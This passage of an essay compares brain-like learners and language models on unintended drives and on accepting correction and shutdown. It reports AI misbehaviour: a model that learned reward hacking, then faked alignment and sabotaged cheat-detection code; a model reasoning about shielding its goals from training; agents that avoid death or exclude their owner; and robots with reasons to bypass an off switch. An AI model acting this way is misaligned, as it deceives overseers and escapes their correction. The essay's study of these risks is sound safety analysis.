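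In the formula, training only reweights behaviours that the pretrained model already has. A brain-like learner starts with no such behaviours, so reward would have to build all of them. That takes much stronger optimisation. Byrnes doesn't think developers could simply reuse the scoring systems they built for language models, because a strong optimiser would find the loopholes in them.

### A short reward function and the values it produces

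Byrnes nevertheless sees some advantages in the second route. Evolution shaped human behaviour in two steps: it produced innate drives, and those drives then shape each person's desires over a lifetime. AI programmers would write the drives themselves, which removes a step. Byrnes also thinks a good reward function would look like readable code. He estimates that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines, but nobody knows what those lines should be.

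Suppose somebody did write them. People could then read the reward function, but the system would choose its plans with its learned value function, which may be much harder to read. (A classic active-inference agent, by contrast, uses its written preferences every time it compares plans.)

Imagine that the tidying robot earns one point for each toy it puts in the box. While the children are awake, they scatter toys and the robot earns 10 points an hour. Once they are asleep, it earns 2. If the robot counts each later hour at 0.9 times the one before, and each situation continues indefinitely, their values are

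$$V_{\text{awake}} = \frac{10}{1-0.9} = 100 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{asleep}} = \frac{2}{1-0.9} = 20$$

The robot now has a reason to keep the children up past their bedtime. The reward function contains no reference to children or bedtime, and the value function correctly estimates future reward in this household. To predict the robot's preference, a reader would need to know both the code and how the family lives.

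The value function can also be wrong, especially about plans unlike anything the system has tried. Byrnes considers this less serious for a system that never stops learning, because the reward function corrects the value function as soon as the system acts. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for experiences that an agent may deliberately avoid because they would change its values, as people avoid addictive drugs. If the value function wrongly favours editing the reward function or sending a copy of the system elsewhere, the correction comes too late. An inspector would most want to predict these plans, but can't do so from the reward function alone.

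### LeCun's case for built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects built-in objectives to make AI easier to control. His 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that uses a world model to search for actions with the lowest predicted cost. Engineers write one part of the cost, and learning cannot change it. Another part, a trainable critic, learns to predict the built-in cost further into the future. The system therefore has an explicit preference component, along with the kind of learned estimate that led the tidying robot to give bedtime a low value.

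In later talks, LeCun has called this approach objective-driven AI and added guardrails, which are further built-in objectives that every plan must satisfy. He contrasts it with language models, whose trained behavior people can bypass with an unusual prompt. This is a real advantage, because if a rule against moving fast near people is part of every search for a plan, people can't remove it with a prompt.

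Byrnes's picture of the brain overlaps substantially with LeCun's proposal, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk notes. But Byrnes wrote in the title of a reply that the proposal "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". Byrnes (2026) explains the general worry in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms look for whatever actions maximise an objective. An objective like "it's good if the human is happy" can therefore lead an AI to drug the human, and a penalty for lying can give it a reason to avoid getting caught.

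One of the drives LeCun suggests, as a basis for empathy, lowers the system's cost when it perceives joy in people nearby. The system might satisfy this drive by drugging people to make them smile. An engineer could add a guardrail against that, but would then have to anticipate other ways the system could produce smiles. The drive also relies on a trained network to recognise joy.

LeCun expects engineers to improve objectives gradually, much as they made jet engines reliable. That seems reasonable for a household robot, whose mistakes people can usually see and undo. Byrnes worries about systems powerful enough to prevent engineers from correcting them further. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the first serious failure of a built-in objective would be small enough to learn from.

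### Could engineers copy the brain's social instincts?

Evolution produced reward-driven learners that care about others, and Byrnes is trying to work out how. According to the Asterisk essay, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired and supplies reflexes and rewards.

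The steering subsystem is hardwired, so it is hard to see how it could respond to learned ideas. The essay's author would feel ashamed to make a mistake in front of an admired scientist, yet the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that brain circuits called "Thought Assessors" learn to predict from a person's current thoughts what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, they connect the innate signal for shame to the thoughts that have preceded it. A new thought of the same kind can then trigger the signal by itself.

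Animal studies make specialised teaching signals plausible. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a remembered song. Singing to a mate suppresses these error signals, so the reward depends on both an internal comparison and the social setting. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. These findings don't explain how compassion works, and the essay acknowledges that Byrnes's theory is not fully worked out.

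An engineered version could help an inspector if each assessor had a known meaning. A plan might then come with separate predictions of pride, fear and harm to others, which would be more informative than a single score. However, Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds to thousands of assessors. His estimate that compassion and norm-following take a few hundred lines at most could still be right, but someone reading those lines might also have to understand many other signals.

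Even a simple instinct can produce preferences that are hard to predict. Byrnes thinks people have an innate tendency to laugh when they detect a little danger but are basically safe, which would explain why babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo and why adults laugh at jokes. But someone who knew only about this instinct couldn't predict which jokes a particular adult would enjoy.

The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* favours copying only selected abilities of the brain, because not everything about people is safe. It notes that neuroscientists still understand little about how brains balance competing rewards or simulate other minds to cooperate. So engineers don't yet have an instinct they could copy.

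### When predictions start to change the world

Byrnes sharply separates what a brain expects from what it wants, whereas Kulveit, like others who use active inference, treats a goal as a kind of prediction. Kulveit told AXRP that the goals people learn may be only indirectly related to the few predictions that evolution fixed, such as a normal body temperature. This is another reason reading the built-in part isn't enough.

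A language model that has only been through pretraining has nothing equivalent to these fixed predictions. Kulveit argues that later training partly supplies them by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. But the model gets them after it has formed most of its concepts, whereas a child has them from the start. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that they are very firmly fixed, since people can undo a large model's safety training for less than a hundred dollars.

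Kulveit also expects pure prediction to be unstable. If a model's outputs change the world and the model then learns from the results, it should become more like an agent and get better at recognising itself. He compares the pretrained model to someone watching a building through hundreds of security cameras, who can find themselves on the screens most quickly by waving.

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own actions in a limited way. The model tries something, gets feedback on whether it worked, and changes. Byrnes and Kulveit disagree about how brains work, but both imply that human text will explain less of a model's behaviour as the model learns more from the consequences of its actions.

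### Proofs that nobody had written

Byrnes took the 99 per cent from an example he called somewhat made-up, in which a model has to produce a difficult proof. One way to divide the credit between the stages of training is to count how many times each stage multiplies the chance of success by ten. The last column describes a harder problem that we made up.

| | Byrnes's example | A harder problem |
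|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with a random network | 10<sup>−50</sup> | 10<sup>−50</sup> |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| After preference training | 1% | 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 30% |
| Pretraining's share of the factors of ten | 95% | 71% |

By this count, Byrnes's numbers give 95 per cent instead of 99, which hardly matters for a guess. More importantly, pretraining's share falls when the problem is far beyond what the pretrained model could do. A model would be very unlikely to solve such a problem by luck during training, so it would have to learn to solve easier ones first.

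The percentage is also a poor guide to a model's motives. Pretraining gets much of its credit for grammar and notation, which a proof needs whatever the model is trying to achieve. The remaining few per cent could still determine whether the model cheats.

Byrnes said in 2025 that the estimate might no longer hold if reinforcement learning grew enough. In February 2026 he described two possibilities. Language models might remain imitators, in which case they could never get far beyond human knowledge. Or developers might find a way to get them far beyond it, but only by making them pursue outcomes as reinforcement-learning agents do, which would make them ruthless by default.

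Results since then have gone well beyond anything people had written. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called its central construction "alien craziness". Another result was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

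In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A few days later, OpenAI established that the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that the answer was *n*<sup>2</sup>.

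It is hard to explain these proofs as what a person would have written, since experts had worked on some of the problems for decades without success. But a model could still imitate how mathematicians take each step and combine the steps in ways nobody had tried. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, gives a reason not to dismiss the human contribution. When the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow, he gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

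We can't tell from the proofs how much each stage of training contributed. But leading models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematics suits that training unusually well, so reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot. If so, Byrnes's second possibility deserves more weight than he gave it in February, when he expected superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI.

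Byrnes could reply that these systems still fall short of his test. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have developed new sciences and technologies from nothing, as people did. Proving a conjecture that somebody else has stated is a much smaller achievement. On 4 December 2026, Byrnes still described the brain's main learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (*My AGI safety research*, 2026). The sealed world is a fair test of open-ended discovery, but models could go far beyond human knowledge in many fields without passing it.

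### Can human-like motives survive superhuman skill?

The proofs have weakened the link between ability and imitation, but they don't show that the models' motives have become less human. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without AI help, yet she knew exactly what it was meant to prove. An observer can predict a system's goal without understanding its methods, just as a customer can predict that a salesperson will push the most expensive car.

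A commenter on Byrnes's February post suggests a third possibility beyond his two options, that a model might begin with human motives from pretraining and keep them as it gets better at pursuing outcomes. Many scientists and company founders already combine the two, pursuing long-term goals without being ruthless. Byrnes replies that if the system learned independently for long enough, it would have to keep whatever ideas worked, and the influence of pretraining would fade.

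UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage in its tests, which slightly supports the commenter's view. But the models may have recognised that they were being tested, and different models proved the theorems.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, questions how separate the two routes will be. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects any move towards learning systems of the kind Byrnes describes to be gradual, probably with language models as components. Robots that take their goals from a language model already combine the two. An inspector of such a system needs to know how much it has learned from the consequences of its own actions, and whether that has changed the motives it took from people.

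Developers could measure this by giving copies of one pretrained checkpoint different amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then comparing how the copies treat people when kindness makes a task harder. The copies should behave much alike if the inherited motives are robust, but those with the most training should be the most callous if Byrnes is right. The developers would first have to build a test that none of the copies recognised as a test.

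## Which unintended drives does each kind of learning produce?

Byrnes's warning about ruthlessness concerns systems much more advanced than today's. But researchers have already found tendencies in existing systems that no designer chose, such as avoiding death in a video game and collecting more keys than needed in a maze. The source of such a tendency determines how much of it someone could have predicted from the design.

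### Curious agents that avoid dying

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents began with no knowledge of the games and learned from their own play, but their training had no planned stages. Few had anything like a body, and none had an explicit preference component.

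The reward was the agent's error in predicting a compressed version of the next screen image. The researchers recorded the game score but didn't train the agent on it. Even so, one version of the agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games.

Training programs usually tell an agent when an episode ends and count no reward after that point. This alone can create a drive to survive, since an agent rewarded at every step gets more reward by living longer. A reward of 1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal to exclude this effect, so death became an ordinary event that returned the agent to the start of the game.

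The agents avoided dying anyway. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which offered little reward because they had seen it many times and could predict it well. In Breakout, every brick the ball removes makes the pattern more complicated, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall.

Survival can have value for an agent even when its reward formula has no term for it, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step where it is now and could go on earning that indefinitely. It counts each step's reward at 0.99 times the one before, so staying alive is worth 100. If it dies, it needs 20 steps to get back to equally interesting territory.

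| Reward per step during the 20 steps after death | Value of dying | Value of staying alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a familiar start) | 83.6 | 100 |
| 1 (a start as interesting as the present place) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (a new level after each death) | 118.2 | 100 |

The same curiosity can make an agent avoid death, ignore it or seek it, depending on what happens after it dies. Someone reading the design could have predicted the result in Breakout only if they knew the rules of the game as well as the reward. By the same reasoning, a curious household robot that people always carry back to an empty hallway would have a reason to avoid being picked up.

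When a single curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, it learned to prolong the rallies until they broke the game's software. In a few games, curious agents scored worse than agents that acted at random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises the score because game designers lay out levels to lead players onwards. Homes aren't designed that way, so a good record in games is weak evidence that a curious robot would do anything useful in one.

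### The television in the maze

A robot that seeks prediction error should get stuck in front of static, as the earlier comparison with a ball showed. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this in the games, so they built a maze to test it. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest of nine rooms. It never got there without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to get there every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

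The remote control made the problem harder because it let the agent cause some of the noise. One of the two versions of curiosity in this test used features meant to capture only what the agent can affect, so an agent using it should ignore a television that flickers by itself, but not necessarily one whose channel it can change.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, had the network predict how noisy each outcome would be and subtracted that from the reward:

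$$r = (s - \hat{s})^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

Here *ŝ* is the predicted observation, *σ̂*² is the predicted noise and *η* is a weight. If static produces an average error of 0.80 and the agent has learned to expect 0.80, the reward averages zero when *η* = 1. Until the agent has learned this, it still gets a reward for watching static.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also used learning progress, the signal that drove the robot dog on the play mat. They used a second network to estimate the error before the latest update. They compared several kinds of curiosity in a simple driving task, with and without an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. The table shows the share of the space that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

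| Source of the reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error, on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but it led to less exploration than two of the alternatives did when there was no noise. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration despite such noise as an open problem.

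Disagreement works because predictors that have all seen plenty of static settle on the same average grey picture, but still disagree about an unopened door. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for plans that keep returning to one uncertain spot. Suppose the disagreement at a doorway is 5 and the background noise is 1. The reward for a plan's first visit is ln 6, or 1.79, while the reward for a second visit that would reveal the same thing is only 0.61. In three grid worlds with a noisy television, five of the seven methods tested fell to almost no successes, while this one and a simpler disagreement method kept succeeding.

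The evidence for disagreement is mixed, however. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) let agents watch static at any point in a maze. Their own method, which rewards an agent only for kinds of surprise it hasn't met before, scored about 0.9. An agent without any curiosity scored 0.85, and none of the other curious agents they tried, including one based on disagreement, beat it.

A novelty reward still attracts agents to noise in recent experiments. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze contained a meaningless random signal. An agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long there as one that simply practised reaching a goal. Its success rate fell only slightly more, by about 11 per cent compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

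These remedies solve the problem of static but don't reduce the agent's reluctance to die. An agent that seeks learning progress has nothing left to learn at a start it has mastered. In the calculation above, the 20 steps after death would then earn 0 instead of 0.1, so dying would lose the agent slightly more reward. Designers who fixed the television problem could easily miss this reluctance, because an agent that stays alive and keeps exploring looks like a success.

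### When control itself is the reward

The T-maze agent gained control as a by-product of learning where the cheese was, then gave up all that control when it entered a trap to eat. Some researchers instead reward agents directly for empowerment, the measure of that control. An agent with only this reward would stay at the cue forever, because entering the trap for the cheese would reduce its empowerment to zero.

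The danger becomes clearer when somebody else is in the room. Suppose the tidying robot can leave a toy in the box or on the floor, and later sees where it is. If nobody interferes, its choice fully determines what it sees, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose the owner takes the toy out of the box half the time. The most information the robot's choice can carry about the later observation falls to

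$$\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

The robot could regain the missing 0.68 bits by keeping its owner out of the room. Its reward counts only control, so it doesn't discourage this unless the designers add something else. The designers chose only control as an end, but they could have predicted from the formula that a drive to exclude the owner would follow, because any person who acts unpredictably on the same objects makes the robot's actions less informative.

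One response is to reward the robot for someone else's empowerment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite experiments in games where agents became adversarial when they minimised a human player's empowerment and helpful when they maximised it. Rewarding the tidying robot for its owner's empowerment would give it a reason not to interfere with the owner's choices. But the robot would still need an accurate picture of what the owner can do, and empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike, whether or not the owner cares about them.

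### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Even an agent with a quite different reward might seek control as a means to other ends. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many final goals give agents reasons to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this idea.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left switches it off for good, while going right lets it settle permanently in any one of three rooms. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so going right is the best choice in the other 18. These counts are the same for any four different rewards.

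Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state *s* as the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

*V\*<sub>R</sub>* is the value of acting perfectly under reward function *R*, and *γ* is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in the state. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and *γ* is very close to 1, the power of being switched off is 1/2. The power of the place with three rooms is 3/4, the expected maximum of three such numbers.

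The theorems also apply to much larger worlds, provided that one set of options contains a copy of the other. They imply that a patient agent in Pac-Man would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score. But an agent that cared only about immediate reward would have no general reason to prefer the branch with more options.

The proofs assume that the world is finite and that the agent sees all of it and acts perfectly for its reward. The main limitation is that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that trained systems rarely act perfectly. They also give an example where the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. Turner later extended the theory to many other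 ways of making decisions and came to consider the focus on perfect action misleading.

The theory may fit one kind of developmental learner unusually well. If a robot invents a new goal every hour and can't predict its later goals, its average success over many possible goals roughly predicts its own future success. Keeping doors open and its battery charged would therefore help with whatever goals come next. But the robot would develop a drive towards control only if its training also rewards it for success at later goals, rather than scoring each goal separately. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the robot that differ only in whether success at later goals is rewarded.

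Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and argues that the theorems don't establish it. The objection seems right about the theorems, because preferring three rooms to none is far from disempowering humanity.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, because people often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, if a robot must choose between a key to the workshop and a key to the kitchen, which key gives it more power depends on whether it wants to build or cook. The problem shrinks when one option offers nearly complete control, and Tarsney accepts that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining that control.

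In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do. Among other biases, he finds one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving the agent's present desires. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that convergence depends on how an AI computes its next action, not just on which plans would work. Seizing the house keys might help with almost any task, but a system that picks actions by imitating a considerate guest may never consider that plan.

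Some supporters of active inference treat the theory as a formal account of instrumental convergence. Every active-inference agent minimises expected free energy, whatever its preferences. Modelling the world accurately, looking further ahead and carrying out plans reliably generally help it do this, so agents with very different preferences would converge on these abilities. Some supporters also speculate that a capable agent might come to value being this kind of agent more than satisfying the preferences people gave it.

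The formula supports part of this argument, since it gives almost every agent a reason to gather information. It doesn't give a similarly general reason to survive or seek control. The T-maze agent willingly ended up in a trap, and an agent that strongly prefers to observe its own shutdown would minimise expected free energy by shutting down. An inspector can therefore predict curiosity from the general formula, but needs the agent's particular preferences and world model to predict more dangerous drives.

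### The coin at the end of the level

In all these cases, the drive follows from what the designers wrote. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that learned to pursue something else even though their reward was correct. These agents played simple games and had no real body or explicit preferences. They learned from scratch, but the designers supplied the reward.

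In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers generated 100,000 different levels so the agent couldn't memorise a route. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find them throughout the level. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner in training. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese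 could be, the agent continued to favour the corner until the area was quite large, even though going there no longer always worked.

The coin agent also shows that inferring a goal from the value function can mislead. The agent was rewarded for the coin, but its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor, which chooses the moves, kept going right and ran through it in all 114 trials. Even an inspector who could read the critic perfectly would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

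In another experiment, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

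*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and explains why training barely reveals the difference. In the training levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but then opens chests as it should, so an inspector who saw only these levels would see nearly the same behaviour from either goal. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent makes long detours.

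Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that come up more often. Keys fit this well, since the agent meets a key before it can open any chest. But simplicity and frequency don't always identify the substitute in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Before the test, a reader could have listed colour and shape as candidates but would have struggled to predict which one the agent would follow.

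Both kinds of learner face this problem, since developers train language models with rewards too. A developmental learner has an extra difficulty if it grows up in one house, where many things never move. Curiosity might help, because a robot that pushes the toy box around would create some of the variety its designers forgot to include. But it would learn the intended goal only if it were still rewarded for toys in the box after the box had moved.

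Continued learning may help even without further reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did only 3.63 per cent better than its baseline at getting misplaced coins, and that gain may have come just from learning to avoid monsters and lava. A second agent kept learning in the altered levels with no information about the reward, and *CoinRun* reports that it pursued the right goal. Lifelong learning makes certificates go out of date, but it also gives a system a chance to notice that two things it always saw together no longer occur together.

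### What language models take from text

The language model that picked up a useless key in a grid behaved like the agent that hoarded keys, but it probably learned this from human writing about games rather than from reward.

Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found a much more serious effect. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although the tasks rewarded none of this. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs.

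The reward explains the cheating but not the sabotage. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model still earned reward for cheating, which suggests that the difference lay in what cheating implied about the model's character. In human writing, someone who breaks the rules to get ahead is often untrustworthy in other ways, unless they had permission. A model that has learned this association can generalise from one rewarded habit to the whole character that usually goes with it.

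The CoinRun agent had no language, so no sentence could have changed what it learned. Training on human text can therefore give a model a kind of unintended drive that a learner without text can't acquire in this way, but it also gives developers an unusually easy way to prevent that drive, provided they think of the right sentence first.

The study shows what can happen but not how often, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks where cheating would succeed. The most troubling result for an inspector is that ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so anyone who tested it only in conversation would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

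A language model also learns that it is the product of training. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect later models. It appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

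This could be an instance of the bias towards preserving one's desires, which Gallow derives for rational agents in general. It could also come from text, which contains plenty of discussion of AI systems that protect their goals from training. The two explanations are compatible, since a system needs both a reason to protect its goals and enough knowledge to see training as a threat to them. A curious robot raised without text would lack that knowledge unless it worked out how it learns. If its designers used a language model to set its goals, the model would supply that knowledge.

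### How much could a reader of the design have predicted?

Neither kind of learning produces a single characteristic drive. Either kind can produce an unintended drive from its objective or from a misleading correlation, but a system can absorb a drive from human text only if the system or one of its components learned from that text.

| Where the drive comes from | Examples | What the design reveals in advance |
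|---|---|---|
| The objective | Avoiding death in Breakout, watching static, keeping the owner out of the room | Often the drive itself, if the reader knows the reward formula and the surroundings |
| A misleading correlation in training | Running past the coin, hoarding keys | Candidates, if the reader studies the training levels, but not which one the agent will learn |
| Human text | Sabotage after learning to cheat | Very little from the reward; the associations lie in the text and in what the model made of it |

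A short reward formula therefore makes a curious robot's drives of the first kind easier to inspect. As Burda and colleagues' agents show, the inspector still has to work out what a harmless-looking formula implies in a particular place. The advantage shrinks once the robot also learns tasks from reward in a house full of accidental correlations. Reading the formula would not reveal a goal like "toys by the door", just as it did not reveal the coin agent's drive to run right.

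The same distinctions determine what a designer can do about a drive. Changing the reward formula can stop a robot from watching static, but it wouldn't have helped the coin agent, which needed a few thousand more varied levels. Telling Anthropic's model that it was allowed to cheat helped, but would have no effect on the other two.

These cases don't show which route produces more unintended drives. Researchers put the television in the maze, kept the coin beside the wall and chose coding tasks that a model could cheat on, so the number of published cases mostly reflects what people decided to look for. A fair comparison would use the same tasks, tests and standard for what counts as a drive on both routes, and no study has yet done this.

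## Which kind of system would more readily accept correction and shutdown?

Inspection will miss some unintended drives, so people also need to be able to correct a system or switch it off while it is in use. Suppose a tidying robot puts toys under the rug instead of in their box. To fix this, an engineer needs a way to change the robot's goal, the robot has to allow the change, and the change has to result in toys in the box. Even if the robot stores its preferences in a file that anyone can edit, it may still drive away whenever somebody approaches to edit them.

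### Changing a goal and getting the behaviour you wanted

Explicit preferences are the easiest to edit. An engineer can raise the preference for "toys in the box" from 0.2 to 0.8, and an active-inference agent will use the new number the next time it compares plans. Language models have no such number. Their developers can rewrite a model's instructions in seconds, but to change a lasting tendency they usually have to retrain the network, and retraining can work in some situations but not others. After safety training, Anthropic's model that had learned to cheat behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. A curious robot's formula for curiosity is easy to edit, but it doesn't specify any of the goals that the robot has already practised.

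An edit to a preference table may not last if the agent learns its preferences by counting what it sees. The agent with counts of 13 for grey, 4 for red and 3 for green has a preference of 0.65 for grey. If an engineer resets the grey count to 1, that preference drops to 0.125, but it returns to 0.65 after the agent has looked at grey walls 12 more times. To make the edit last, the engineer would also have to stop the counting or repaint the walls.

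Retraining an agent with a new reward can also leave its old goal in place, as happened with Brown and Young's maze agents. To remove the agents' learned preference for crosses, the trainers would have had to include crosses that earned no reward.

### When a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot aims to benefit the person but isn't sure whether the action it is considering would do so. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait, so the person can allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

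Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a well-informed person allows the good action and switches the robot off before the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

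This works only if the person's decision depends on the value of the action. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act.

Suppose the stakes are the same, but the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot's confidence that the action is good is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. The robot should wait if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be.

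| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a person who never errs | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error at all |

Sometimes people wouldn't want a robot to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain about what its owner wants would treat the owner like the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning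 that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about the wishes of a person it considers irrational.

A robot that learns over its lifetime should become more certain of what its owner wants, which weakens its incentive to let the owner switch it off. Keeping it less certain than its evidence warrants would make it worse at its job, and the loss would grow with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their off-switch game. If the robot could learn elsewhere whether an action was good, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. A curious robot is likely to have other sources of information.

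The game's biggest assumption is that the robot already aims to benefit the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem and instead proposes a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates. Nobody has shown that the curious robots or active-inference agents described so far aim to benefit the person.

### Adding a reason to stay on

A curious robot gets something from being switched on that has nothing to do with its owner's benefit. The following extension of the game is ours. Let *k* be the value the robot places on staying on to explore, measured on the same scale as the action. Assume that shutdown costs the robot all of *k*, that the person never errs, and that the person ignores *k* when deciding whether to press the switch. The two options are then worth

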